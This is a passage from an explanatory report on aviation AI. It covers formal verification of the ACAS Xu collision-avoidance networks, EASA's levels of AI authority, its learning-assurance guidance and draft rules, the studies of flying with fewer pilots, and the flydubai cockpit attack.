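| 2. Distant, much slower intruder: clear of conflict is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
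| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: advise a turn | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, flying the same way but slower: advise a turn | 42 | Proved | 3 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out | Not given |
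| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away after a strong left: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 6 hours |

Property 6 sounds like common sense, but the researchers had to put numbers on it before a program could check it. The intruder is between 12,000 and 62,000 feet away and at least 40 degrees to one side of the nose. It is flying in the opposite direction, to within 0.3 degrees. Both aircraft may fly at any speed the system covers, there is no vertical separation, and the previous advisory was clear of conflict. The aircraft are therefore on nearly parallel tracks. An intruder 12,000 feet away and 40 degrees to the side will pass at a distance of about

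12,000 × sin 40° ≈ 7,700 feet.

An intruder behind is already flying away. In either case a turn would serve no purpose.

Reluplex then searched for any combination within these ranges in which another advisory scored at least as well as "clear of conflict". It split the problem more than half a million times and found none. Simulations could not have proved this, however many were run. But the proof covers far fewer situations than "far away" would normally mean, because the permitted headings make up less than a thousandth of all possible headings. It does not cover an intruder crossing from the side at the same distance.

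The researchers also had to interpret the counterexamples. For property 8, the counterexample confirmed a discrepancy between the network's advice and the table's that had appeared in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network. For property 2, they decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable and that the system did not need to satisfy the property. The networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, so a turn may continue even when the intruder is distant.

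### Good answers and a collision

Each of the ten properties concerns a single output, but an encounter involves dozens of outputs in a row, and the aircraft moves after each one. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) checks the networks together with the aircraft's motion. It makes the task easy by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

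The researchers rounded the networks' inputs, which left a finite number of situations to examine. They started from every possible near collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no vertical separation, and worked backwards one second at a time, running the networks to see which earlier situations could have led there. If a path reached back to before the intruder came within range, about ten nautical miles away, the system had failed to prevent a near collision.

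The first such path usually turned up in less than a minute. The original networks, without rounding, failed in the same way. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. In another, the networks switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured direction to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different inputs to a network.

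Random simulation is a poor way to find such cases. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near collisions in 1.5 million simulated encounters when both aircraft were at the same altitude, and about one in 21 million when the aircraft were converging vertically.

Over the full range of intruder speeds, Bak and Tran could prove safety only for the version with rounded inputs, and only if the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (roughly 590 to 710 knots), which is faster than airliners cruise. They showed that proofs about individual answers are not enough to establish that the aircraft will avoid a collision, but not that the networks are worse than the table. The table might fail in some of the same encounters, since a slow aircraft cannot always get out of the way of a fast one.

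### Keeping the table

One remedy, called a safety net, is to keep the parts of the table that cover situations where the networks are unreliable, and have the aircraft use them in those situations. This loses much of the saving in memory. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, worked with five tables of 944 megabytes, one for each previous advisory. The networks that replace one table need about 0.5 megabytes, but adding a safety net raises the total to at least 65 megabytes.

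They also compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks agreed in 92 to 99 per cent of cases where the table gave clear of conflict, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of cases where it ordered a turn. These tables are larger than the one Julian and colleagues used for training, so the networks may not be the only cause of the disagreement. Julian and colleagues had reported 90 to 94 per cent agreement on turns for their single large network. Still, a high average can hide poor performance on turns, because most situations do not require one.

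Boniol and colleagues propose using binary decision diagrams instead of neural networks. A binary decision diagram stores a table as a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the inputs and merges any branches that lead to the same answers. Neighbouring situations usually have the same advisory, so many branches merge. The diagrams need 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes per table and reproduce its advisory exactly for every entry. For a single intruder, they solve the memory problem that led researchers to neural networks. However, they do not keep the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to choose an advisory when there are several intruders.

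When Boniol and colleagues checked the ten Reluplex properties on these exact copies, four failed for at least one table. They see this as a discrepancy with what Reluplex had proved. The conflict is smaller than it sounds, because two of the four properties concern scores, which the diagrams do not contain, and the other two failed only for previous advisories that Katz and colleagues had not checked. But someone still has to decide whether the table or the property is wrong, because proving that a network matches its specification does not show that the specification is right.

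### Larger networks and camera images

Verification programs are now tried on much larger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual contest in which programs try to prove or disprove properties of networks within a time limit. The 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on each node's values, layer by layer, and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose to settle it. The rules allow at most six hours for a whole set of problems, slightly longer than Reluplex took to prove property 5 for one network.

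The ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 weights each, are now among the smaller networks in the contest. Its main track included image classifiers with up to 3.8 million weights, and an extended track included one with 138 million. The programs attempted proofs on networks of these sizes but did not necessarily complete them, and Kaulen and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

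Networks that process camera images are harder to verify partly because of their size, since the largest image classifier has 150,528 input values and an ACAS Xu network has five. The bigger problem is that nobody can write down the correct answer for every possible image. Katz and colleagues could specify when a distant intruder requires no turn because their inputs were distances, angles and speeds, and the right answer followed from geometry. No similar formula identifies the images that contain a runway, which is why developers use neural networks for the task.

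Researchers therefore usually prove a weaker property called local robustness. They take one labelled image, allow each pixel value to change by a small amount, and check whether any such change can alter the network's answer. In one of the contest's problem sets the permitted change is 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. Such a proof covers faint noise in that image, but not the same runway in fog or from another angle, which would change many pixels by far more. It also does not show that the network will be right about other images. The two networks in that problem set classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

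A more ambitious approach makes physical quantities the inputs again. Another of the contest's problem sets comes from a system that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Its developers trained a second network to generate the camera image from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network had only these four inputs, so they could state properties in terms of where the aircraft was.

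Such a proof applies only to images that the second network can generate. If that network cannot produce an image of a wet taxiway at sunset, the proof does not cover that scene. The developer would still need evidence about the data and the training, which EASA calls learning assurance, to show that the generated images represent what the camera will see in service.

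## Europe's draft rules for machine learning in aircraft

EASA has published more detail than the FAA on the evidence it expects for a machine-learned system, although much of it is guidance or still in draft. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) sets out the overall plan in terms of "AI trustworthiness", whereas the FAA avoids talking about trust in AI. The technical detail is in a series of concept papers. The latest final version is *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 02 (March 2024).

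### Who decides and who can intervene

EASA sorts AI applications by how they divide authority between the system and its "end user" (in a cockpit, the pilot). At level 1 the pilot makes every decision and takes every action. At level 2 the system can choose and carry out actions, but the pilot oversees it and can override it at any time. At level 3 the system has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or has no part in the operation.

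The 2023 roadmap had only these three levels. EASA (2026) added level 0 in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities. This level covers AI that analyses information without interacting with a user or contributing to a decision. The examples in the table illustrate the definitions and are not approved systems.

| Level | Division of authority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | The system analyses data and has no link to a decision | Calibrating a cabin temperature sensor |
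| 1A: augmentation | The system supplies information; the pilot decides and acts | Marking nearby aircraft in a camera image |
| 1B: cognitive assistance | The system helps to compare or select options; the pilot decides and acts | Ranking airports for a diversion |
| 2A: cooperation | The system acts within a fixed division of tasks; the pilot can override it | Taxiing along a cleared route |
| 2B: collaboration | The system and pilot share a goal and can redivide the tasks; the pilot can override it | Taking over the radio while the pilot deals with an engine failure |
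| 3A: supervised advanced automation | The system decides and acts; a person monitors remotely and can override it | Flying a cargo aircraft with a supervisor on the ground |
| 3B: unsupervised advanced automation | The system decides and acts; nobody intervenes | Choosing where to land after that aircraft loses its radio link |

An application moves from level 1, assistance, to level 2 when the system starts to act. If a network recommends a diversion airport and the pilot enters the new route, the application is level 1. The same network giving the same advice is level 2 if it enters the route itself and the aircraft turns unless the pilot objects. Developers of cockpit assistants tend to stress that their products are on the level 1 side of this line. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, describes FOR-DEC AI, which helps crews organise information and compare options.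 Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says that "the pilot remains the decision-maker".

Advanced automation begins when the person no longer has full oversight. EASA considers that levels 1 and 2 do not affect the current accountability rules, because the pilot remains accountable for the flight. It expects accountability at level 3 to need separate treatment.

EASA has not settled the boundary between levels 3A and 3B. Issue 02 distinguishes them by whether a person supervises the system, and the roadmap by whether a person can override it. If a supervisor on the ground is responsible for ten aircraft and can override any of them, but is busy with one, the other nine would be at 3A under the roadmap and arguably at 3B under Issue 02. EASA says level 3 will need further adaptation.

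A conventional autopilot has roughly level 2 authority, since it carries out actions under a pilot's oversight. EASA's guidance does not apply to it, because engineers wrote the autopilot's rules. If a manufacturer replaced it with a trained network and changed nothing else, the new autopilot would be a level 2 application.

Overriding a system may not help, even if a person can do it at any time. The captain of Qantas 72 reacted at once but could not prevent the dive. EASA acknowledged in its conference paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested that authorities ask applicants whether people can realistically do what is expected of them when something goes wrong.

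### The cap on critical functions

The AI level describes how much authority a system has, not how much harm it could do. A level 1 display could lead a pilot into a hillside, while a level 2 system that controlled the cabin lights could do little harm. EASA therefore also applies the usual design assurance levels, and how much evidence it asks for depends on both.

For now, EASA will accept networks trained by supervised learning at design assurance levels C and D only. That excludes any network whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, the limit is level D. EASA says it has little operational experience with its own guidance and that there is not yet an agreed way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives. It intends to revisit the cap as experience grows.

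Designers can sometimes give a component a lower assurance level because an independent component would catch its errors. EASA does not permit this reduction for items inside the machine-learned part of a system. This appears to rule out, at least initially, using a level C network to control a level A function with a simpler, verified monitor ready to take over.

### Learning assurance for a landing camera

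Within the cap, EASA asks for learning assurance. The developer must show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance. The model must also perform adequately on data it has not seen (generalisation) and cope with variations in its input (robustness).

EASA worked out the basic process with Daedalean, a Swiss company, in a study published in March 2020. According to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*, the study used a visual landing guidance system as its example. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA calls the new process W-shaped. It adds a second V because the developer verifies the model twice, after training it and after installing it on the aircraft's computer.

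Suppose a company wants to build a landing aid of this kind for small aircraft. A forward-facing camera takes images, a network finds the runway's corners in each one, and conventional software turns the corners' positions into guidance on a display.

**Intended function.** The company first has to say what pilots will use the aid for. The pilot flies the approach, so the application is level 1. If the pilot can also see the runway, a wrong indication might be a major failure condition, and level C would be enough. If the pilot relies on the display to descend through cloud, the same error could cause a crash, and the network would need level A or B, which EASA does not yet accept. The company can therefore apply for approval of only the clear-weather version, even if both versions use the same network.

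**Operational design domain.** EASA wants the company to define the operating conditions for the whole system and, in more detail, for the machine-learned part. The system's conditions might be daylight approaches to paved runways from within two nautical miles. The network's operational design domain would add the range of brightness, blur and viewing angles in the images.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Five kinds of light, six of weather, ten distances and eight types of runway give

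5 × 6 × 10 × 8 = 2,400 combinations.

At 100 images for each combination of conditions, the company needs 240,000. If it adds five levels of dirt on the lens and five crosswind angles, it needs 6 million. EASA says this is particularly difficult for inputs with many dimensions, such as images.

**Data.** The images must cover the domain in realistic proportions, and their labels must be correct. If labellers consistently place the runway's corners at the edge of the grass instead of the edge of the tarmac, the network will learn that error and then pass any test labelled the same way. The company also needs to keep the test images separate from the training images, and should divide them by airport because two frames from the same approach are almost identical.

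**Training.** The company chooses the network's structure and a measure of error, then records these choices for a reviewer to assess. EASA asks developers to manage the trade-off between bias and variance. A network with high bias is too simple and misses real patterns, such as how a runway's outline changes with distance. A network with high variance has learned the quirks of its training images, such as the hangars at one airport.

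**Generalisation.** The company then has to estimate how the network will perform on images from service. One standard statistical result says that, with 95 per cent confidence,

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 ÷ 2n),

where n is the number of independent test images. If the network gets 1 per cent of 10,000 images wrong, its true error rate is at most about 2.2 per cent. With a million images the limit falls to about 1.1 per cent, so a hundred times as much testing reduces the margin only tenfold. The result also assumes that the test images come from the same mix of conditions as the images in service.

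Even 1 per cent is far above the limit for a major failure condition, which is about one in 100,000 per flight hour. The company would have to show that the rest of the system, perhaps by comparing successive images, prevents most errors on individual images from becoming wrong guidance.

**Robustness.** The company also tests how much the output changes when the input changes. EASA is concerned about changes too small for a person to notice and about foreseeable conditions such as glare or worn runway markings. It sees formal verification as a possible way to compensate for the lack of useful coverage analysis, but doubts whether the method can handle large models.

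**Integration.** The company usually has to change the trained network before it will run on an aircraft's computer. It may round the weights to save memory, for example. If the camera has 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree view, one pixel covers about a metre at two nautical miles. A rounding error that shifted the runway's estimated position by one pixel would hardly matter, but an error of 20 pixels could direct the pilot to the side of a narrow runway. The company therefore repeats its checks on the installed version.

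EASA also requires "explainability", meaning that the system must give people understandable and relevant information about how it reached its result, in time for them to use it. Here the display could show the detected corners over the camera image, so that a pilot would notice if the network had outlined a taxiway.

**Monitoring in service.** After approval, the system must record data so that the company can monitor its safety, for instance as cameras age, and so that investigators can examine any accident. The network must stay fixed while in use, because EASA describes learning in operation as incompatible with current certification processes.

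EASA accepts that some uncertainty may remain after these steps and asks for measures to reduce the remaining risk. The company might add conventional software that compares the guidance with satellite navigation and blanks the display if the two disagree. The pilot would lose the aid but would no longer be following a wrong indication.

Many of these steps lack an established test for how much evidence is enough. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, EASA's announcement of the results, the agency managed a two-year research project called MLEAP to look for practical methods. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and a company called Numalis carried out the project, which studied generalisation, data completeness and robustness.

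### What is binding and what is proposed

EASA has no AI-specific regulation in force yet. The general aviation rules apply to every aircraft system, whatever its technology, and EASA can set additional conditions for a particular project.

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024 | Binding law, which reaches aircraft mainly through aviation rules |
| Special condition on machine learning | April 2022 | Final, for projects to which EASA applies it |
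| Concept Paper Issue 02 | March 2024 | Final guidance, not binding |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposal, consultation closed |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft guidance, consultation closed |
| Second rule proposal | Planned for 2026 | Not yet published in September 2026 |

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including data governance, transparency and human oversight. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules will take account of those requirements. EASA must therefore decide what evidence would satisfy these general requirements in an aircraft. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed further amendments to the AI Act and the aviation regulation.

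EASA began its part of the work with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it published on 10 November 2025. The notice proposes general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the notice covers levels 1 and 2, as well as both supervised and unsupervised learning.

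The second proposal is supposed to apply these general specifications to particular areas of aviation. Manufacturers need it because the general text will not by itself change the rules for approving an aircraft, licensing a pilot or running an airline. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 sets of regulations that the agency intends to amend.

Proposed Issue 03 is at an earlier stage, since it is draft guidance, not a draft rule. EASA (2026) released it on 3 June and said that it extended the guidance to level 3 and to operations where the human user may be remote or absent. It also added symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit logic or stored knowledge, and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error using rewards. Comments closed on 12 August. The draft shows developers how EASA is thinking about advanced automation, but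 it does not authorise them to fly anything.

EASA's concept papers are not generally binding, but EASA can make their guidance binding on an applicant. It may refer to a concept paper in a certification review item, which is similar in purpose to an FAA issue paper. It can also impose a special condition where existing rules do not cover a new feature. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition that requires applicants to use EASA's first concept paper for level 1 systems.

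### The missing industry standard

EASA's rules would state what a developer must achieve. For much of the engineering detail, developers are waiting for the standard ED-324, which the US body SAE International will publish as ARP6983. The responsible EUROCAE committee's web page, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The earlier target was June. An early vote on the draft, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments.

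The first issue of the draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE covers only frozen models trained by supervised learning. Developers must also carry out the usual analysis of failures, and they may not use the standard for airborne functions above level C, which is also EASA's limit for aircraft. For air traffic control software, the draft goes one level higher than EASA will accept, so complying with the standard would not guarantee approval.

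The standard also leaves out human factors and information security. It could help the company show that the landing camera's network finds runways accurately, but not that pilots notice when the network is wrong. It also wouldn't cover tampering with the training images. The committee is preparing separate reports on both subjects, also due at the end of 2026, and reports on reinforcement learning and practical examples, due by mid-2027.

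The committee and the regulator describe the problem differently. EUROCAE says on its page that AI has "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", while EASA warns in its roadmap that people often confuse unpredictability with a lack of determinism. The difference affects the choice of tests, since repeating the same input many times would detect randomness but would not show how the model handles new images.

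### Reactions and the first applications

The consultation on NPA 2025-07 was due to close in February 2026, but Ryan reports that it closed in March and that EASA had not answered the comments as of September. There appears to be little public record of what manufacturers and pilots' unions told the agency. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists Amazon, Boeing, Thales, the simulator maker CAE and the FAA among the members of the group that helped develop the proposal.

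Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports worries that compliance will be expensive and could slow development, but attributes them only to unnamed stakeholders and experts. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for companies that would have to comply, describe the European approach as top-down, with standards coming first. The FAA, by contrast, has let Collins Aerospace work out what evidence would be acceptable for a single low-risk function. A general framework should save later applicants from negotiating everything from scratch, but its drafters have to write much of it before they have seen many finished systems.

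No machine-learned cockpit system appears to have received EASA approval under the special condition so far. The best-documented candidate is Daedalean's PilotEye, which uses cameras and neural networks to warn pilots of small aircraft about drones, gliders and other traffic that may not broadcast its position. *Behind the Scenes*, Daedalean's own account in Future Transport-News, says that its partner Avidyne applied to the FAA for approval in December 2021 and asked EASA to validate it at the same time. *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, August 2025) still described an effort to certify the company's technology.

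In the undated article *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first European applications to be runway-overrun warnings, followed by traffic detection, within 12 months. Both would leave the pilot in charge. EASA's roadmap had reported in 2023 that level 1 applications for small aircraft were already going through certification, so even pilot aids are taking years.

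### Why the dates differ

The roadmap gives these periods for the introduction of AI in airline flying and air traffic management.

| Level | Period in the 2023 roadmap |
|---|---|
| 1: assistance | 2023 to 2025 and beyond |
| 2: human-AI teaming | 2025 to 2035 and beyond |
| 3: advanced automation | 2035 to 2050 and beyond |

Some press accounts use an older timetable. AIN's *Joint Machine Learning and Neural Network Study Support EASA Guidance* (2021) reproduced a plan that ran only through 2035. EASA later explained that it had based the original dates on forecasts from major companies in large commercial aviation, and that an aggressive schedule had helped it produce early guidance. It moved the dates after hearing from the industry again.

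Even the newer dates are predictions. EASA expects level 2 systems that help airliners fly with fewer pilots around 2035, but says this is "not a formal target". It thinks full autonomy will probably come after 2050, although drone makers want to move faster.

EASA is consolidating its guidance and drafting rules in a phase that runs from 2024 to 2027, according to Waller's presentation *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. A developer could therefore read EASA's draft guidance on level 3 in 2026, at least nine years before the agency expects such systems in airline service.

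## One pilot in cruise: the European study of smaller crews

Aircraft manufacturers have asked EASA whether airliners could fly with fewer pilots at the controls. Their case relied mainly on automation already in cockpits, so their proposals test how much a second pilot adds to safety even without machine learning.

EASA considered two versions. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), two pilots take off and land together, but during the cruise one flies alone while the other sleeps, for up to about two and a half hours at a time. In single-pilot operations, one pilot is alone in the cockpit from take-off to landing. EASA treated this version as something it might allow later.

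European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet, and in any aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. They already let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes in cruise and then take 20 minutes to wake up fully. Under eMCO, the other pilot would be alone for much longer.

Airlines put extra pilots on their longest flights so that some can rest while two stay at the controls. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) write that eMCO is meant to reduce the number of pilots needed on long-haul flights. They expected little economic benefit unless regulators also let crews work longer hours, and they found no sign of such a plan. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, says the purpose of the proposal is to lengthen those hours.

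### Two simulator experiments

EASA commissioned a study from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The researchers listed what a two-pilot crew must handle in flight, from radio calls to fires, and asked how each task would change with only one pilot awake. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments.

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the larger experiment, in which nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. In the first scenario, a passenger fell ill and the cabin crew called the cockpit four times, the last time to report a heart attack. Four of the nine lone pilots summoned their colleague after the first or second call. The other five waited for the last call, by which time they had to plan a diversion. Pilots said that on a real flight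 they would also hesitate to wake a captain for what might be nothing.

One pilot chose to divert to Lisbon without noticing that strong crosswinds had closed the airport. He discovered the mistake while explaining his decision to the returning captain. In another crew, it was the captain who first chose Lisbon, shortly after coming back, so the error was not limited to pilots flying alone.

In the second scenario, two hydraulic systems failed. All nine pilots completed the emergency checklist alone, with the autopilot still working, but three rated their mental workload at least 8 out of 10. One accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because another alarm sounded.

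The procedure barred the returning pilot from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes, to allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. Five of the nine returning pilots broke this rule in the first scenario and six in the second. Several called it unrealistic, especially for a captain, who is responsible for the flight. The returning pilots had spent their time away in a briefing room or at a coffee bar, not asleep. A groggy pilot might be just as eager to help but less able to.

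The second experiment did include sleep. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes five crews who arrived at an A320 simulator at three in the morning after about three and a half hours' sleep. Two crews completed the full rest period. For the other three, the researchers closed the destination airport after 67 minutes, so the flying pilot had to wake his colleague. They simulated an engine fire three minutes later.

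The crews with a newly woken pilot pressed the engine fire button after an average of 1.0 minute, compared with 0.9 minutes for the two rested crews. But one of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act and left his colleague to do both jobs. The sample is also too small to be reassuring. If sleep inertia seriously impaired one crew in four, an experiment with three crews would miss the problem 42 per cent of the time:

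0.75³ ≈ 0.42.

The pilot who stayed on duty may be the greater worry, because four of the five reported high fatigue while flying alone and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Some of the fatigue came from the early start and a ban on coffee and snacks. The study had no comparison group with two pilots awake throughout, so the researchers could not tell how much being alone contributed. They had wanted ten crews, but only five volunteered in ten months of recruiting. They suggested that the lack of pay, the hours and the political sensitivity of the subject may have put pilots off.

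### What the second pilot does

A second pilot can take over if the first becomes incapacitated. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US accident data from the 1980s. In 51 cases of incapacitation on scheduled airline flights, the other pilot landed safely. On charter and other on-demand flights, there were 32 cases, all on aircraft with a single pilot, and 32 deaths. The difference is hard to dismiss, although the comparison is not entirely fair because charter aircraft tend to be smaller and less automated.

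They also cite an estimate that medical problems incapacitate a pilot 0.45 times per 10 million flight hours. If every case on a single-pilot airliner ended in a crash, the rate would be

4.5 × 10⁻⁸ ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 45

times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. The final report gives a higher figure, about one in a million, for sudden and complete incapacitation among pilots aged 55 to 65. A single-pilot airliner would therefore need a system that could reliably take over. Under eMCO the resting pilot could do so, but someone or something would first have to notice the problem and wake them.

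Pilots are fairly good at noticing when a colleague in the next seat is incapacitated. In a 1971 simulation, the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect subtle incapacitation, and 90 seconds on average. Manufacturers plan to use monitoring systems, but the researchers found no sensor that could match a person. If a flight attendant checked on the pilot every 15 minutes instead, a pilot who fell ill at a random moment would wait seven and a half minutes for help on average. Many cargo flights have no cabin crew to make these checks.

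Partial incapacitation seems to be far more common. About 6,300 pilots answered the study's survey, and 4,161 of them gave information on incapacitation or impairment. On average, they had noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, which would mean once in every 200 rest periods of two and a half hours. The survey did not define "subtle incapacitation", and the answers probably include ordinary tiredness. Pilots who had seen a colleague struggle may also have been more likely to respond.

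The second pilot also catches mistakes. Suppose a pilot makes a serious mistake on one flight in 1,000 and a colleague catches nine out of ten. An uncorrected mistake then occurs on one flight in 10,000. Without the colleague, the rate rises to one in 1,000 unless the pilot or a computer catches some of the mistakes. A computer could check that the pilot has shut down the right engine, but Rutten and colleagues found no system or procedure that could replace cross-checking in general, including on decisions such as where to divert.

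Some obstacles are more basic. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully. In that time a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask. The pilot at the controls would have to stay strapped in for the other pilot's whole rest period, which is longer than the two hours or so healthy pilots usually go between toilet breaks.

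Simons and Maher (2025) add that data from existing long-haul flights cannot establish how alert a lone pilot would be. Pilots on those flights also take turns resting, but the one at the controls is not alone.

### What the study concluded and what EASA did next

The researchers concluded in June 2025 that safety equal to that of a two-pilot crew "can currently not be demonstrated" for eMCO. They did not estimate how many more accidents there would be, and their finding does not prove that the proposal is unsafe. Manufacturers had not given them details of several systems meant to make up for the missing pilot, so the researchers could not judge whether those systems would work. But as with any new system, the applicant must supply the evidence.

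EASA said the result matched its expectations, since it had already made clear that cockpits would have to change. It shifted its rulemaking to a "smart cockpit" that would reduce pilots' workload and monitor their alertness. Airlines would first use this technology with two pilots on board, and EASA would consider smaller crews only after that experience showed a safety benefit. Dubois, in *Daily Memo*, called this a change of heart at the agency.

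EASA paused regulatory steps towards smaller crews, while Airbus was expected to continue its research, according to afm.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns*. The two-pilot rule still applies in late 2026, and there appears to be no firm date for changing it.

### The case for each crew size

When EASA began work on a possible eMCO rule, it argued in *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)* that new technology had made aircraft systems more resilient and given pilots better support. Manufacturers envisage aircraft that would avoid other traffic and begin an emergency descent automatically. A pilot who had slept properly might also be more alert for the landing, although the A320 experiment gave mixed results on this.

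Supporters can also point out that a second pilot is an imperfect safeguard, since Air France 447 crashed with three pilots in the cockpit. Pilots who see the same confusing instruments can misunderstand them in the same way. If better automation prevented more mistakes than a second pilot catches, a smaller crew could be safer.

That is possible, but manufacturers could install the same automation and keep both pilots. To justify removing one, they have to show that the aircraft is as safe as today's two-pilot aircraft. It would probably be harder to show that it is as safe as a future two-pilot aircraft with the same equipment.

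Pilots' unions regard the second pilot as a safeguard that technology should support rather than replace. After the study came out, a pilots' statement said that science now supported their concerns. It added that this was "not a final verdict". Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* attributes the statement to the pilots' international federation. The unions have jobs to protect, but the evidence on incapacitation and cross-checking does not depend on their motives.

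### Flydubai 1073: an attack inside the cockpit

The case for two pilots depends on both wanting to land safely. On 30 September 2026, a flydubai Boeing 737 MAX was flying from Dubai to Tel Aviv when, according to investigators in the United Arab Emirates, the copilot attacked the captain with an emergency axe. Gulf News' *flydubai incident* reports their allegation that the copilot planned to crash the aircraft into the passenger terminal at Tel Aviv's airport. The investigation was still under way, and no court had ruled on the allegations.

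Two other flydubai pilots were travelling as passengers because they were due to fly the aircraft back to Dubai. One of them noticed the cockpit door repeatedly opening and closing. Investigators say this pilot used the access code to enter, while Newsit's *Bίντεο από την πτήση της Flydubai* quotes the captain as saying that he himself unlocked the door from inside, injured and lying on the floor. Both accounts may be true. The off-duty pilot, a flight attendant and several passengers restrained the copilot. The two off-duty pilots then regained control of the aircraft and landed at Tabuk in Saudi Arabia.

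One of the flight's two pilots was allegedly the danger, and the other resisted him until help arrived. The pilots who landed the aircraft were on board only because of the airline's schedule, and an ordinary two-pilot flight would not have had them.

Removing the second pilot would remove one possible attacker, but also the person best placed to resist. Suppose each pilot has the same very small chance, p, of attempting an attack, and a colleague in the cockpit can stop a fraction s of attempts. The risk of a successful attack is then

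two pilots: 2p × (1 − s)

one pilot: p.

In this simple model, two pilots are safer than one if one can stop the other in more than half of all attempts. eMCO is the worst arrangement because it still has two possible attackers, and either could wait until the other is resting, which brings the risk close to 2p.

This has happened with a conventional crew. On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings copilot who was alone in the cockpit locked the door and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Báo Gia Lai's *Bảo vệ buồng lái khi nguy cơ đến từ chính phi công* reports that EASA responded by recommending at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, then relaxed the advice in 2016 and restored it in May 2026. The second person can be a flight attendant. If the resting pilot slept outside the cockpit, an airline following this advice would need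 someone else in the cockpit for two and a half hours.

EASA says a future smart cockpit would also need a way to prevent security threats. Software that could overrule a hostile pilot could also mistakenly overrule a pilot who poses no threat. Because such a failure could be catastrophic, the software's developers would have to meet the strictest standard.

### What aviation professionals accept

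People who work in aviation are divided on AI. EASA (2025) surveyed professionals across Europe on eight hypothetical uses of AI and asked how comfortable they were with each, how much they trusted it and whether they accepted it. Their average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint. EASA did not give the number of respondents when it announced the results.

About two-thirds rejected at least one of the eight uses. That sounds more hostile than it is, because if people judged each use independently, a rejection rate of only 13 per cent per use would produce the same result:

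1 − 0.87⁸ ≈ 0.67.

In practice, someone who dislikes one use of AI probably dislikes others too, so the average rejection rate was likely higher. The survey covered professionals' views on AI in general rather than on smaller crews, so it cannot show whether passengers would board an airliner with one pilot or none.

The respondents' main concerns included privacy, accountability, safety and the limits of AI's performance. A strong majority wanted regulators to supervise its use. Respondents also feared that people would lose skills if AI took over their tasks. Pilots in the A320 experiment had a related worry that flying alone would give junior pilots fewer chances to learn from experienced ones.

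## Emergency Autoland: full authority when no pilot can fly

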